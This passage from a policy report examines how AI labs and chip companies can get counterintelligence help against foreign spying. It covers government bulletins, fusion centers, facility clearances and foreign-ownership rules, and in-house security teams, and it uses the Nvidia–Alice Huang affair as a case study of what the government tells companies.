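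But suppose a lab finds 400 such accounts, all registered to small companies in Singapore. The lab can't tell from the warning, and may not be able to tell from its own records, whether they belong to a Chinese AI company, a university research group or a customer testing a product. An agency might be able to match the payment details or network addresses with intelligence it already holds, but an analyst would have to examine the lab's evidence. Of the six services, the lab has received general threat information and now needs an assessment.

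The warning is even less help with human spying. The lab won't learn from it that a foreign service has approached one of its researchers, and a chip designer may have no use for it at all. Publishing a warning also reveals what American agencies have noticed to the people behind the activity, which is a good reason to leave out the details that one company would most want.

NCSC's bulletins deal more directly with recruitment. The August 2025 bulletin *Safeguarding Academia* is for universities, but much of it applies to an AI lab. It describes a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for American semiconductor experts on behalf of unnamed clients and offered more than $300 an hour. The firm was a front for China's military. A security manager at a chip company could use that example unchanged in a training session.

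The bulletin also explains why an ordinary job offer can be a concern. Foreign governments recruit experts in AI and chips partly because hiring the person can be worth more than stealing the technology. In one case, a recruitment center backed by the Chinese government offered a materials expert at a US government laboratory $550,000 a year in research funding, along with subsidized housing and free schooling for family members.

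Joining a foreign talent program isn't illegal in itself, which limits what any agency can do about it, but hiding the connection can be illegal. James Lewis, a physics professor at West Virginia University, asked for time off from teaching to care for a new baby, then spent most of fall 2018 working in China while collecting his full salary. He pleaded guilty to fraud in 2020. To catch similar concealment, a company can require employees to disclose outside jobs and check what they disclose, without treating every foreign contact as suspicious.

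In 2021, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal authorities about his ties to a Chinese recruitment program. In April 2025, after serving his sentence, he took a full-time post at a graduate school in Shenzhen. Investigators can pursue a scientist for lying about a foreign employer, but they generally can't stop a scientist from openly working for one. A lab that fears losing a researcher this way may be better off improving the researcher's job than contacting a counterintelligence agent.

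NCSC may now have fewer people to answer questions. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization meant to cut her office's staff by more than 40%. The reorganization kept NCSC. The universities bulletin is now on the office's archive site, so a firm that can't find NCSC guidance on the main site should also look there, and should check the date before giving old guidance to staff.

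### State fusion centers

Fusion centers are offices where state and local agencies share intelligence with each other and with the federal government. States set them up after the September 11 attacks to help prevent terrorism, and some now also work on counterintelligence. A company doesn't need a clearance or a government contract to get in touch with one.

Fusion centers' interest in foreign spying seems to be growing. In July 2026, fusion center directors told the House Intelligence Committee that their national association had recently created a counterintelligence subcommittee to improve coordination, Legis1 reports. Witnesses came from the centers for Northern California and Northern Virginia, which have many AI labs and data centers. Florida lawmakers had also proposed a statewide counterintelligence unit within the state's law enforcement department.

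A center may be able to brief a company's staff or introduce its security manager to local investigators. It is probably most useful as a second route to the FBI, especially for a company whose calls to the field office have gone unanswered. An analyst at the center may know which squad handles these cases and be able to reach someone there. But the witnesses said that information sharing between federal and state agencies still needed work, so a company that gives a report to a fusion center should also send it directly to the FBI.

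Before sending anything, the company should ask whether the fusion center has an analyst who works on counterintelligence. Many centers spend most of their time on crime, terrorism and large public events, and may not know how to handle an email offering an engineer $2,000 for a white paper. Federal rules also generally require reasonable suspicion of criminal conduct before a federally funded criminal intelligence system can keep information about a named person, and an offer of consulting work may not meet that standard.

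The ACLU of Florida argued that the state's proposal could be used to suppress protected speech. Fusion centers work with many police agencies, so a company that names an employee in a report may have little idea who will read it. It is safer to start by describing the approach and the person who made it, and to name the employee only if an investigator needs to speak to them.

### When the helping agency wants something

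An agency that helps a company may also make requests that the company finds hard to refuse. The NSA's December statement was partly a response to a dispute over such a request. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

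The NSA answered that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," but DiMolfetta reported that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released three days before the NSA's, announced no pause. It said the companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

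These accounts could all be true. The NSA may have asked for a pause, the companies may have agreed to something less, and the agency may believe that this doesn't slow technology. The request might also have been sensible, since a weakness in widely used encryption could do enormous damage if the wrong people learned of it. But the NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it has its own interest in who knows about these weaknesses and when.

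There is no public evidence that the NSA tied its help against spies to the companies' cooperation on cryptography. But if a lab depends on one agency to tell it when a foreign service is targeting its employees, its executives may feel pressure to cooperate for fear of losing those warnings, even if nobody threatens to withhold them.

The June order creates a similar difficulty. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the framework "voluntary in form" but says it builds significant institutions, including classified testing by the NSA. Morgan Lewis thinks taking part may bring a developer credibility and closer ties to the government. It also advises developers to examine how the government would protect their models, what it could use them for and how long its access would last.

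Those questions matter because hackers can steal from the government too. Nextgov reported in November 2026 that hackers had breached an unclassified intelligence system at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A lab that gives the government an unreleased model in the hope of better security may also give foreign intelligence services another place to look for it.

A company can accept help without agreeing to everything that comes with it. When an official makes a request, the company should ask whether it is legally binding and, if so, under what law, and should ask for it in writing where classification allows. The manager who receives warnings about spies should preferably not be the person who negotiates over research or access to models, so that a disagreement about one doesn't interrupt the other. If a small company needs the same person to do both, an outside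 lawyer can handle the negotiations. The company should also stay in contact with the FBI, so that it has somewhere else to take a report if its relationship with the NSA deteriorates.

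## Seeking a facility clearance or building an in-house team

A firm that needs more help than this can try to get a facility clearance, which would bring it into DCSA's system, or build its own counterintelligence team. For most AI labs, a team is the better first step. A clearance takes many months, requires classified work that the lab may not want, and does little to protect most of the people a foreign intelligence service would approach. But it can make a lab's leaders eligible to hear classified warnings, which the lab cannot buy, so a lab that wants government work anyway may reasonably do both.

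### Finding a sponsor and applying

A company can't sponsor itself for a facility clearance. It needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it, which the eCFR allows at any stage of a contract that requires classified access, including the bidding. A lab's likeliest sponsor may be a contractor, such as one that runs a classified Army network and wants the lab's engineers to adapt a model for it. A cleared contractor that chooses an uncleared subcontractor for classified work must ask DCSA to start the process, according to Ashley Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on a job board for people with clearances.

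DCSA rejects facility clearance requests that show no obvious need for classified access. Wanting information about foreign spies doesn't establish that need, and neither does a contract that only calls for background checks or entry to a military base.

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it emails the company, which then has 20 calendar days to upload its governance documents and forms, and 45 calendar days in total to submit its key managers' fingerprints and requests for background investigations. DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing or incomplete. Many companies send a chart of their employees when the agency wants a chart of the companies above them in the ownership chain, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. A startup financed through several funds should draw the ownership chart before anyone offers to sponsor it.

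Every cleared company must appoint three officials who hold clearances. DCSA decides which other directors and executives need them, and which ones the company may formally exclude from classified information. Its list of key managers can include an investor who never attends meetings but can veto board decisions. Clearance is harder for a lab run by someone who isn't a US citizen, because federal regulations allow a non-citizen to be the senior management official only in exceptional circumstances.

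A DCSA roadmap lists the steps that remain after a firm meets the day-45 deadline: approval of the managers' clearances, the agency's own vetting, a solution to any foreign ownership problem, and an orientation meeting.

DCSA says it can't give an average processing time. ISI Defense's *A Guide to Facility Security Clearances* estimates several months to a year. ISI sells help with the process, so it has some reason to make it sound difficult, but Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, longer than ISI's estimate. DCSA told small businesses in 2024 that 20% of cases are complex or show signs of risk. A lab with overseas investors is likely to be in that 20% and should probably plan for a year or more. It may not be able to count on an interim clearance either, because DCSA's 2021 handbook rules that out while questions about foreign ownership are unresolved.

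Jones cites DCSA budget figures that put the backlog at 247 pending cases in fiscal 2025, down from 307 and 482 in earlier years. DCSA issued 1,132 clearances in fiscal 2025.

DCSA charges no fee and pays for processing. The company pays to comply with the rules, mainly for staff time. For instance, if a small lab's security manager earned $160,000 and spent half of each week on the program, that time would cost $80,000 a year before benefits. Keeping classified material on site requires a separate approval and probably some building work. The training, reporting and inspections continue for as long as the company holds the clearance. Few companies lose one; in fiscal 2025, DCSA invalidated 24 and revoked none.

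### What foreign investors have to give up

A company with foreign investors can get a clearance if it limits what they can do. It must report its foreign interests on form SF 328, and DCSA then weighs each one. The factors in the eCFR include any record of espionage against American targets, the sensitivity of the information the company would see, and whether a foreign government has a direct or indirect stake. A 10% holding owned by a Canadian pension fund could therefore get easier treatment than one owned by a Chinese state company.

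The measures get stricter as the investor's power increases. The table's examples come from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*. Slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association, show the same progression.

| The foreign investor's position | Usual measure | What the company must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake and no right to a board seat, such as a British citizen with 10% | Board resolution | The board names the investor and certifies each year that the investor can't get at classified information |
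| Minority stake and a right to a board seat, such as a Danish company with 25% | Security control agreement | At least one outside director who is a US citizen with a clearance |
| Majority stake or effective control | Special security agreement | Outside directors outnumber the owner's directors, and access to the most sensitive secrets may need a further government finding |
| Majority stake or effective control, with stricter separation | Proxy agreement | The owner hands most of its say in running the company to US citizens with clearances |

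An article in Corporate Compliance Insights explains that even a 5% foreign stake can require one of the milder measures, and that a veto over board decisions may require more. But most companies with foreign ties don't have to rebuild their boards. ISI Defense's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs* describes a tougher version of the board resolution as the most common measure DCSA uses.

A lab can reduce the difficulty by raising money without giving up votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. An entity belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust chooses most of the directors. Anthropic presents the trust as a way to balance profit with its public mission, but the arrangement also leaves outside investors little power to direct the company.

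DCSA considers more than votes, and it can ask a company to change its loan agreements or depend less on foreign income. A lab that gets half its revenue from one foreign government may have to explain that relationship even if the government owns no shares.

### Whether a clearance would solve a lab's problem

Suppose a lab has 400 employees, 150 of whom aren't US citizens, and its main product is a commercial AI model. An overseas fund owns 15% of the lab and has a board seat. A contractor sponsors the lab for a small classified project, and after about a year DCSA clears the lab and 20 of its staff.

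The lab now has a DCSA representative, a new outside director, and a few leaders who can receive classified warnings up to their clearance level. But the engineers training the commercial model do no classified work, so an approach to one of them may still fall outside DCSA's reporting rules.

Employees born abroad can get a clearance if they are U.S. citizens, and the rules accept a naturalization certificate as proof of citizenship. Noncitizens can get only a "limited access authorization," which DCSA grants in rare cases to people with unusual skills urgently needed for a classified contract. The authorization doesn't cover Top Secret material or intelligence information.

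Classified warnings about foreign spies usually rest on intelligence information. The lab's leaders might therefore learn that a foreign service is pursuing one of the 150 but be unable to tell that person what they know. They would have to ask officials for an unclassified version of the warning, just as an uncleared lab would.

Some of these employees may also be the ones who most need help. *The Espionage Threat to U.S. Businesses* (Priestap and Triplett, 2020) reports that foreign services may look for people with family or financial ties to their countries. A threat to a parent's job can put pressure on a researcher who has no wish to spy. Even without a clearance, the lab can offer that researcher confidential advice, a lawyer, and a promise that reporting the threat won't end their career.

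A lab should seek a clearance mainly for the classified work, and treat the counterintelligence help as a useful extra. A lab that took on classified work only to get that help would be changing its board and part of its business for a service aimed at a twentieth of its staff.

### What the largest companies have built

The largest AI companies have been hiring their own specialists. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000, which would put the annual cost of Anthropic's 33 hires at roughly $7 million to $17 million before stock. The counts depend on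 how Revelio sorts jobs, though, and some of these hires may spend most of their time on hackers or leaks to the press.

In August 2025, OpenAI appointed as its global head of corporate security Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. It has also hired from the CIA, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The company has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces," and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

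Divided offices limit what a recruited employee can overhear or photograph in passing, but they do much less to stop someone who is allowed in the room. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, of planting the recorder in the company's conference room.

That is why the companies also want investigators. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator who can piece together access records, computer logs and interviews, and check suppliers. The job requires at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and pays $230,400 to $500,000 plus stock. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised a similar but more junior role that asked for three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000.

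Hiring someone with a personal clearance doesn't clear the company, and that person can't pass classified warnings on to uncleared colleagues.

Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The American Prospect found an advertisement for an analyst on another team, which covers external threats, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year. The analyst's subjects include "nation-state targeting of the AI sector", terrorism, crime and activism. The company's national security advisory council includes former senator Roy Blunt, former CIA deputy director David Cohen and former NSA cybersecurity head Dave Luber.

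Former intelligence officials know whom to call in Washington, but companies may hire them as advisers for other reasons too. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush to hire them to AI companies' hopes of winning contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A small lab shouldn't assume that it needs a retired senior intelligence official as an adviser to protect its engineers.

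A technology firm may need better hiring checks. Anthropic told investors that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities," and that state-backed actors or competitors could pressure employees after they join. Other labs should take the warning seriously because Anthropic says such applicants have already targeted it. However, the warning doesn't include the number of cases, and companies list risks in investor filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

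A lab can make such a deception harder at little cost by checking identity documents on a live video call, finding a former employer's phone number independently instead of using the one on the résumé, and meeting a new hire in person before granting access to anything valuable. Huxiu reports that some security chiefs also recommend financial checks and even lie detector tests. Federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, with limited exceptions, so a lab should talk to a lawyer before following that advice.

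An in-house team can also frighten the people it needs to hear from. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after investigating how they had handled sensitive information. They dispute the company's account and accuse it of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Whoever is right, an engineer who associates the security team with dismissals may not report an odd dinner with a stranger. In *Economic Espionage and the Growing Case for Corporate Counterintelligence*, Slattery, a former senior counterintelligence official at the FBI, recommends a transparent policy, clear oversight and respect for employees' privacy.

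Senior executives pose a different problem because the security team works for them and can't overrule them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns about a relationship, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026) argues that chief executives need counterintelligence training. Such training is sensible and cheap, but the head of security should also be able to take concerns directly to the board.

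### Buying intelligence and sharing it

A firm that can't afford its own analysts can hire outside ones for part of the work. Strider sells companies intelligence about state-backed threats, and Trenchcoat Advisors, which Priestap and Triplett founded, advises businesses on protecting themselves from foreign governments. A good outside analyst can search foreign company registers, patents and professional profiles to find out who is behind an investor or a consulting firm. That may be enough to show a lab that a company offering $2,000 for a white paper has no real staff.

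These vendors make more money when their customers are worried. Strider's chief executive says foreign governments target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Priestap and Triplett wrote that government agencies had "neither the inclination nor the resources to protect individual companies." Priestap led the FBI's Counterintelligence Division from 2015 to 2018, so the claim deserves some weight. But the NSA has since said it is working with AI labs against foreign spies, which suggests the claim is now too strong for the largest labs. It is probably still about right for a ten-person startup.

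A firm can test a vendor on one real case before signing a contract. It might hand over a suspicious email and ask who sent it, what evidence supports the answer, and how confident the analyst is. A report that attributes the email to China's Ministry of State Security based on a website's registration country is of little use. The firm should also limit what it tells the vendor, because a vendor that knows the weaknesses of 20 AI labs is a target for spies too.

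Labs could learn a fair amount from one another for almost nothing. If an applicant uses the same photograph under four different names at four labs, each lab may see only a slightly strange candidate. A shared list of photographs, email addresses and fake companies could expose the deception within a day. DCSA can make this kind of connection for cleared contractors because all their reports go to one place.

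Uncleared labs would have to make their own arrangements for sharing reports of suspicious approaches. Because they compete for the same staff and customers, a lab may not want its rivals to know which of its researchers a spy approached. A careless list of suspects could also shut an innocent applicant out of the whole industry. The labs can avoid much of this by sharing details of the approach without naming their employees, and they should check any match with the list before rejecting an applicant. Even then, they might learn that one sender wrote to all of them but never find out whom the sender works for.

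### What each course can supply

The table compares the two courses by the six services and adds what a firm with no security staff can manage.

| Service | With a facility clearance | With an in-house team | With no security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| General threat information | Public and classified reporting, up to the level of the clearance | Public material and paid reports | NCSC's free bulletins |
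| Training | DCSA's courses, required for cleared staff | Lessons built around the firm's own work, for everyone | An hour for all staff, using free material |
| A named contact | A DCSA representative | Someone down the hall, who must still build a link to the FBI | One manager who has met an FBI agent |
| Assessment of reports | Comparison with other contractors' reports and with intelligence, but no promised reply | A quick answer from open sources and the firm's own records | Basic checks, and a vendor for the worrying cases |
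| Specific warnings | Cleared managers can hear classified ones if officials decide to share them | Only what officials volunteer, though the team may spot an approach itself | Only what officials volunteer |
| Investigation | The FBI or a military service decides | An internal inquiry into company records and staff | A lawyer and perhaps a hired investigator |

An in-house team is best at training and assessment. It can train all 400 employees of a lab instead of 20, and it can review a suspicious email the same afternoon. It can also act on what it finds by blocking a sender or restricting an account, without waiting to hear whether a foreign government was involved.

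A company can't buy classified threat information or an official investigation, and a facility clearance doesn't guarantee either. An in-house team can establish that an employee copied 3,000 files to a personal account, but it can't obtain the employee's bank records without consent or ask a source in Beijing where the files went. The team can still make the FBI more likely to take the case by saving the evidence and writing a clear account of what happened.

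Few small firms can afford a full-time specialist. A $200,000 salary would take up about 7% of the budget of a startup that spends $3 million a year. The startup would do better to give the job to a founder for a few hours a month. Priestap and Triplett advise companies to identify their most critical assets and then look for weaknesses around them, including among employees and suppliers. At a startup, those assets may be one set of model weights, a training method and the three people who understand it. The founder can limit access to the weights and the method, and talk to the three people about how someone seeking that information might first approach them.

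A firm of about 100 people could add counterintelligence to an existing security manager's job and keep a vendor on call. It can hire a dedicated investigator once that manager receives more reports than they have time to check. The firm can wait to seek a clearance until a customer offers classified work that it would want even without access to a DCSA agent.

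## The Nvidia case: what a company was told and when

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, can afford any security team it wants, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has close ties to President Trump. Yet Huang says he learned from a newspaper that American officials suspected a businesswoman close to him of working for Chinese intelligence. Nobody has proved that suspicion. Reporting and congressional testimony from November and December 2026 describe in unusual detail what the government tells a company it has reason to protect.

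### What officials suspected and who knew

The woman is Alice Huang, who isn't related to the chief executive, Jensen Huang. She was a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. On October 29, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Revell (2026) summarized the story for Fox Business in *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, and wrote that she met Jensen Huang several times while she was under American surveillance.

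The Times reported in a second story, on November 22, that she had been in extensive contact with China's main spy agency in 2025 and that US intelligence had tracked those communications (relayed in Tangermann, 2026, *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia*). If this account is right, some American agencies had grounds for concern at least ten months before the public did.

Trump reportedly knew as well. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (2026) cites a Newsweek report that he was briefed on the findings about a year earlier and took no action. The Commerce Department was also investigating Megaspeed, but over exports of AI chips. There is no public sign that its investigators knew about the suspected spying, or that the Energy Department knew, although it had given Huang a security clearance.

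Three House chairmen wrote about her on November 5 and called her a "publicly reported" intelligence asset, which suggests that they were relying on the press. Huang told House committee leaders in a written statement on December 1 that he did not believe she was a spy, and he repeated this to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated," IANS reports.

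America 2.0's *Jensen Huang* (2026), an online tracker of the evidence, still rated the claim as alleged on November 11, because no official had confirmed it on the record and prosecutors had charged nobody. On December 6, CBS News reported that the FBI was investigating whether Alice Huang had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires certain people working for foreign interests to register with the government. The act is a disclosure law, so even a conviction wouldn't necessarily show that she was a spy.

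### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia had reason to be wary of Megaspeed in 2025, though not because of spying. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that he learned by email of a meeting between Jensen Huang, two senior Nvidia executives, Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. They had discussed a Singapore government investigation of Alice Huang. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on."

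According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed attorney, then took what he called a "strange issue" to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls. Kessler sent him to the enforcement staff, who said it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. In October 2025 Teter told Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed.

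The enforcement staff were probably right to refuse Teter, because anything they told him might have reached the subject of the investigation. When asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility." He also believes that Huang withheld information from him, so the lawyer talking to the government may not have known the most important facts.

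No official has publicly described warning Huang or Nvidia's directors before October 29, 2026. On November 8, Huang acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, and the board opened an investigation. The board also said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national or company security. That statement is weak evidence, because the board vouched for Huang before it hired its investigator, according to YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026).

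Trump said Huang had told him he knew nothing about the alleged spying. EconoTimes' *President Donald Trump Backs Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang as Board Hires Counsel* (2026) reports that Trump also said the FBI was looking into a matter involving Huang, without describing its scope. Huang resigned within days. On November 23 the board restored him at Trump's request. Viviani's *White House defends Trump's Nvidia intervention* (2026) reports that the White House's top economic adviser later defended that step.

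### What Huang told Congress

Huang gave a sworn interview to the leaders of two House committees on December 1. That evening, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reported that he was unaware of public FBI warnings about Chinese spying and did not know that Chinese intelligence was interested in his technology. It also reported that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his phone and computer in China at least once.

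Three days later the committee released the transcript with a list of highlights, House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The highlights put two of these points more cautiously, saying that she "could have had access" to his devices and that he didn't recall whether he knew of the Chinese interest. The Republican majority wrote both summaries and was openly critical of Huang, so the milder wording is the safer guide. Neither summary establishes that she took anything.

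By the committee's count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times. His testimony is therefore a poor record of what officials or colleagues may have told him over three years, though he has consistently said he learned of the suspicion from the Times.

### Whether Nvidia has a facility clearance

No public source establishes whether Nvidia holds a facility clearance. Much of the coverage concerned Huang's own clearance, which is separate. Cash (2026), in *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions*, makes this distinction and asks whether Huang's clearance was connected to classified work by Nvidia, but doesn't answer.

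Huang's personal clearance is better documented. CNN reported that the Energy Department granted him a Q clearance, which allows access to highly classified nuclear information, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2019. *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays CNN's finding that he held it until at least March 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it ended when Huang left Nvidia in November and that Huang was "quite unlikely" to get another, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026). On either account, Huang had a clearance throughout 2024 and 2025.

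Nvidia has worked on government supercomputers for years, so one of its legal entities could well be cleared. But a laboratory can buy chips from an uncleared company, and Huang could have needed access for meetings at the laboratory. The Energy Department also grants its own facility clearances to companies that do its nuclear work, so even if Nvidia has a clearance, it may not have a DCSA representative.

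### What each service would have changed

The table compares what happened with what each of the six services might have added. The last column assumes that Nvidia was a cleared contractor under DCSA.

| Service | What happened | What it might have changed | At a cleared firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General threat information | The FBI had published warnings, and Huang said he was unaware of them | Little, unless someone had put them in front of him | Classified reports as well, which a busy executive could also miss |
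| Training | Huang didn't recall whether he had received any for his clearance | He might have recognized a contact he should report | Required, but no harder to forget |
| A named contact | Teter took his question to export officials | A counterintelligence officer might have asked who was meeting Huang and why | An assigned DCSA representative |
| Assessment of reports | No report to a counterintelligence agency is publicly known | An analyst could have checked her name against intelligence | A clearer duty to report, but still no assessment until somebody did |
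| Specific warnings | No warning is publicly known | Probably the most, if it had come early | No guarantee of one |
| Investigation | US intelligence reportedly watched her, but Huang testified that the FBI never questioned him | Little for Nvidia unless investigators shared something | The same |

A named contact could have helped because Teter's question was about more than exports. He knew that a foreign government was investigating an executive who had access to his boss. A counterintelligence agent would probably have asked how often the two met and whether she had been near his devices. The agent might have told Teter nothing, but the government would have learned more.

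Huang already had a security clearance, so clearing Nvidia as a company would have added less than it seems. The House committee says the terms of his clearance required him to disclose the relationship, and he didn't recall whether he had. If Nvidia had been cleared, it would also have had a facility security officer to remind him, but that officer would have worked for him.

The value of a specific warning depends on when it came. Huang said he met Alice Huang in late 2023 and stayed in "sporadic" contact until a few months before his interview. In October 2025, at about the time of Trump's reported briefing, Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. A warning at that point could have ended the contact months earlier and given Nvidia a reason to examine his phone and computer. It might also have alerted the employees Alice Huang asked for a government affairs job in China in May 2026,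 although Nvidia turned her down anyway.

A warning in early 2024 would have been much more useful, but nobody has said publicly when American officials first suspected her. Officials would also have needed to tell a director or the general counsel as well as Huang, because Nvidia could not have checked its systems if only he had been told and he had kept it to himself.

### Why Nvidia apparently got no warning

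It is hard to believe that the government lacked a channel to Nvidia, though it might lack one to a ten-person startup. Huang held a high clearance, although officials might have needed to approve further access before showing him the underlying intelligence. He could speak to the president, and he joined a White House advisory council in March 2026. Nvidia had also hired 16 counterintelligence specialists that year, and an agency could have called any of them.

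Officials may instead have kept quiet to protect an investigation. This is plausible for 2025, when US intelligence was reportedly tracking Alice Huang's communications. Huang was close to her and might have told her about a warning, even without meaning to. The law, including the rules on classified information and surveillance, would also have limited what officials could tell an employer.

This explanation is weaker for the period after the Times published the story, when silence could no longer keep the suspicion from her. Yet five weeks later, Huang told senators that the FBI had never interviewed him (Evans, 2026, *Live Updates*). In a post the day after that hearing, Curlee (2026) wrote that Nvidia still had his devices. Investigators sometimes interview a central witness late, so the delay doesn't prove neglect, but it doesn't look like an urgent effort to assess the damage.

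A third possibility is that someone decided not to warn Huang. Shanklin (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*, says Trump reportedly chose to do nothing, and Esposito (2026), in *Trump's Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot*, says Trump kept the information from Huang. Both articles appeared on the day of the first Times story and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it. "Took no action" could also mean that Trump left the matter to his agencies, and the FBI can normally decide for itself whether to warn someone.

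In *The Nvidia Honeypot*, Figliuzzi (2026), a former head of FBI counterintelligence, considers Trump's inaction a bigger story than the relationship. CNN's Jamie Gangel reported that Huang's ties to Trump may have affected how the FBI handled the concerns, according to Raw Story's *'Where was the FBI?'* (2026). Curlee concludes that someone ordered investigators not to look. No published evidence establishes such an order, and the shortage of FBI counterintelligence staff could also have contributed.

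It is also possible that officials warned Huang and he ignored them, but he denies knowing of the suspicion and no official has contradicted him. He had other reasons for caution, since he had attended the meeting about Singapore's investigation and Nvidia later cut off Megaspeed. But those were signs of a possible export problem, and a person could take them seriously without suspecting espionage.

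The public record best supports the explanation that Trump or the agencies decided not to warn Nvidia. They may have done so to protect an investigation, at least at first. The record gives little support to the idea that officials wanted to warn the company but had no way to do it. A wider program could therefore have assigned Nvidia an agent and still not given it the information it most needed.

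### Whether there are other Nvidias

Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr, law professors at the University of Virginia, think the problem may go well beyond one company. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, published on the national security site Lawfare on December 8, Deeks and Eichensehr (2026) argue that Congress must find out whether there are "other Nvidias," meaning key companies "at risk of and oblivious to espionage." They want Congress to push both the executive branch and companies to improve their defenses.

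"Oblivious" fairly describes Huang's account of himself. If the reports are right, though, American officials had noticed a possible threat to Nvidia and apparently didn't tell the company. With a small lab, the government might be oblivious too, because an agency is much less likely to be watching the people around a founder it has never heard of. Nvidia's experience may therefore be weak evidence of how often small firms miss out on warnings that an agency could have given.

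Congress has so far asked more about Nvidia's conduct than the government's. Goldman (2026), in *I’m a counterintelligence expert*, asks why the FBI and CIA didn't stop the relationship and why Congress isn't investigating that. NPR's *Republican wants FBI and CIA answers before questioning Nvidia chief* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted to know before the hearings what the two agencies knew and whether anyone had warned Huang. To settle the matter, the agencies would have to say when they first suspected Alice Huang, whether anyone proposed a warning and, if so, who turned it down.

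## Deciding which firms a wider program should serve

A government that wants to help more companies against foreign spies has to choose among them, because it doesn't have enough agents to help every technology firm. David Feith would start from his "counterintelligence threshold," the point at which a company's technology becomes worth stealing. He made this case to the House Intelligence Committee at a hearing that Legis1 listed for September 2, 2026.

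### How well Feith's argument holds up

Feith's premise is that startups and other private companies now produce much of the technology that matters to national security. He gives no figure, but the claim is easy to accept for AI. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for a think tank aligned with President Trump, Mahmood (2026) says Chinese operatives want American developers' model weights and trade secrets, such as training methods. The trade secrets are hard to protect because many engineers need them to do their jobs. Companies without a famous model can also have such secrets.

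Feith then argues that a company can become important very quickly. A prototype suddenly works, or a new material becomes essential to missile production, and Chinese intelligence has reason to want something from a firm that few officials had heard of six months earlier. These examples are hypothetical, and he names no startup that became important so fast. Such a rapid change is plausible for AI, where a small team can test an idea in weeks, but less plausible for fusion, where a company usually spends years building machines and raising money in public view. An annual review might catch most fusion companies, but it could easily miss an AI startup.

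He is right that Washington has no systematic way to notice such companies, but officials have noticed some early. Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023) reports that General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, told a House committee that the agency had urged a number of American companies to secure their AI because adversaries would target it. The FBI also has a counterintelligence team for quantum technology. In both cases, though, officials already knew the field mattered, and they still had no routine for finding the next important company in a field they weren't watching.

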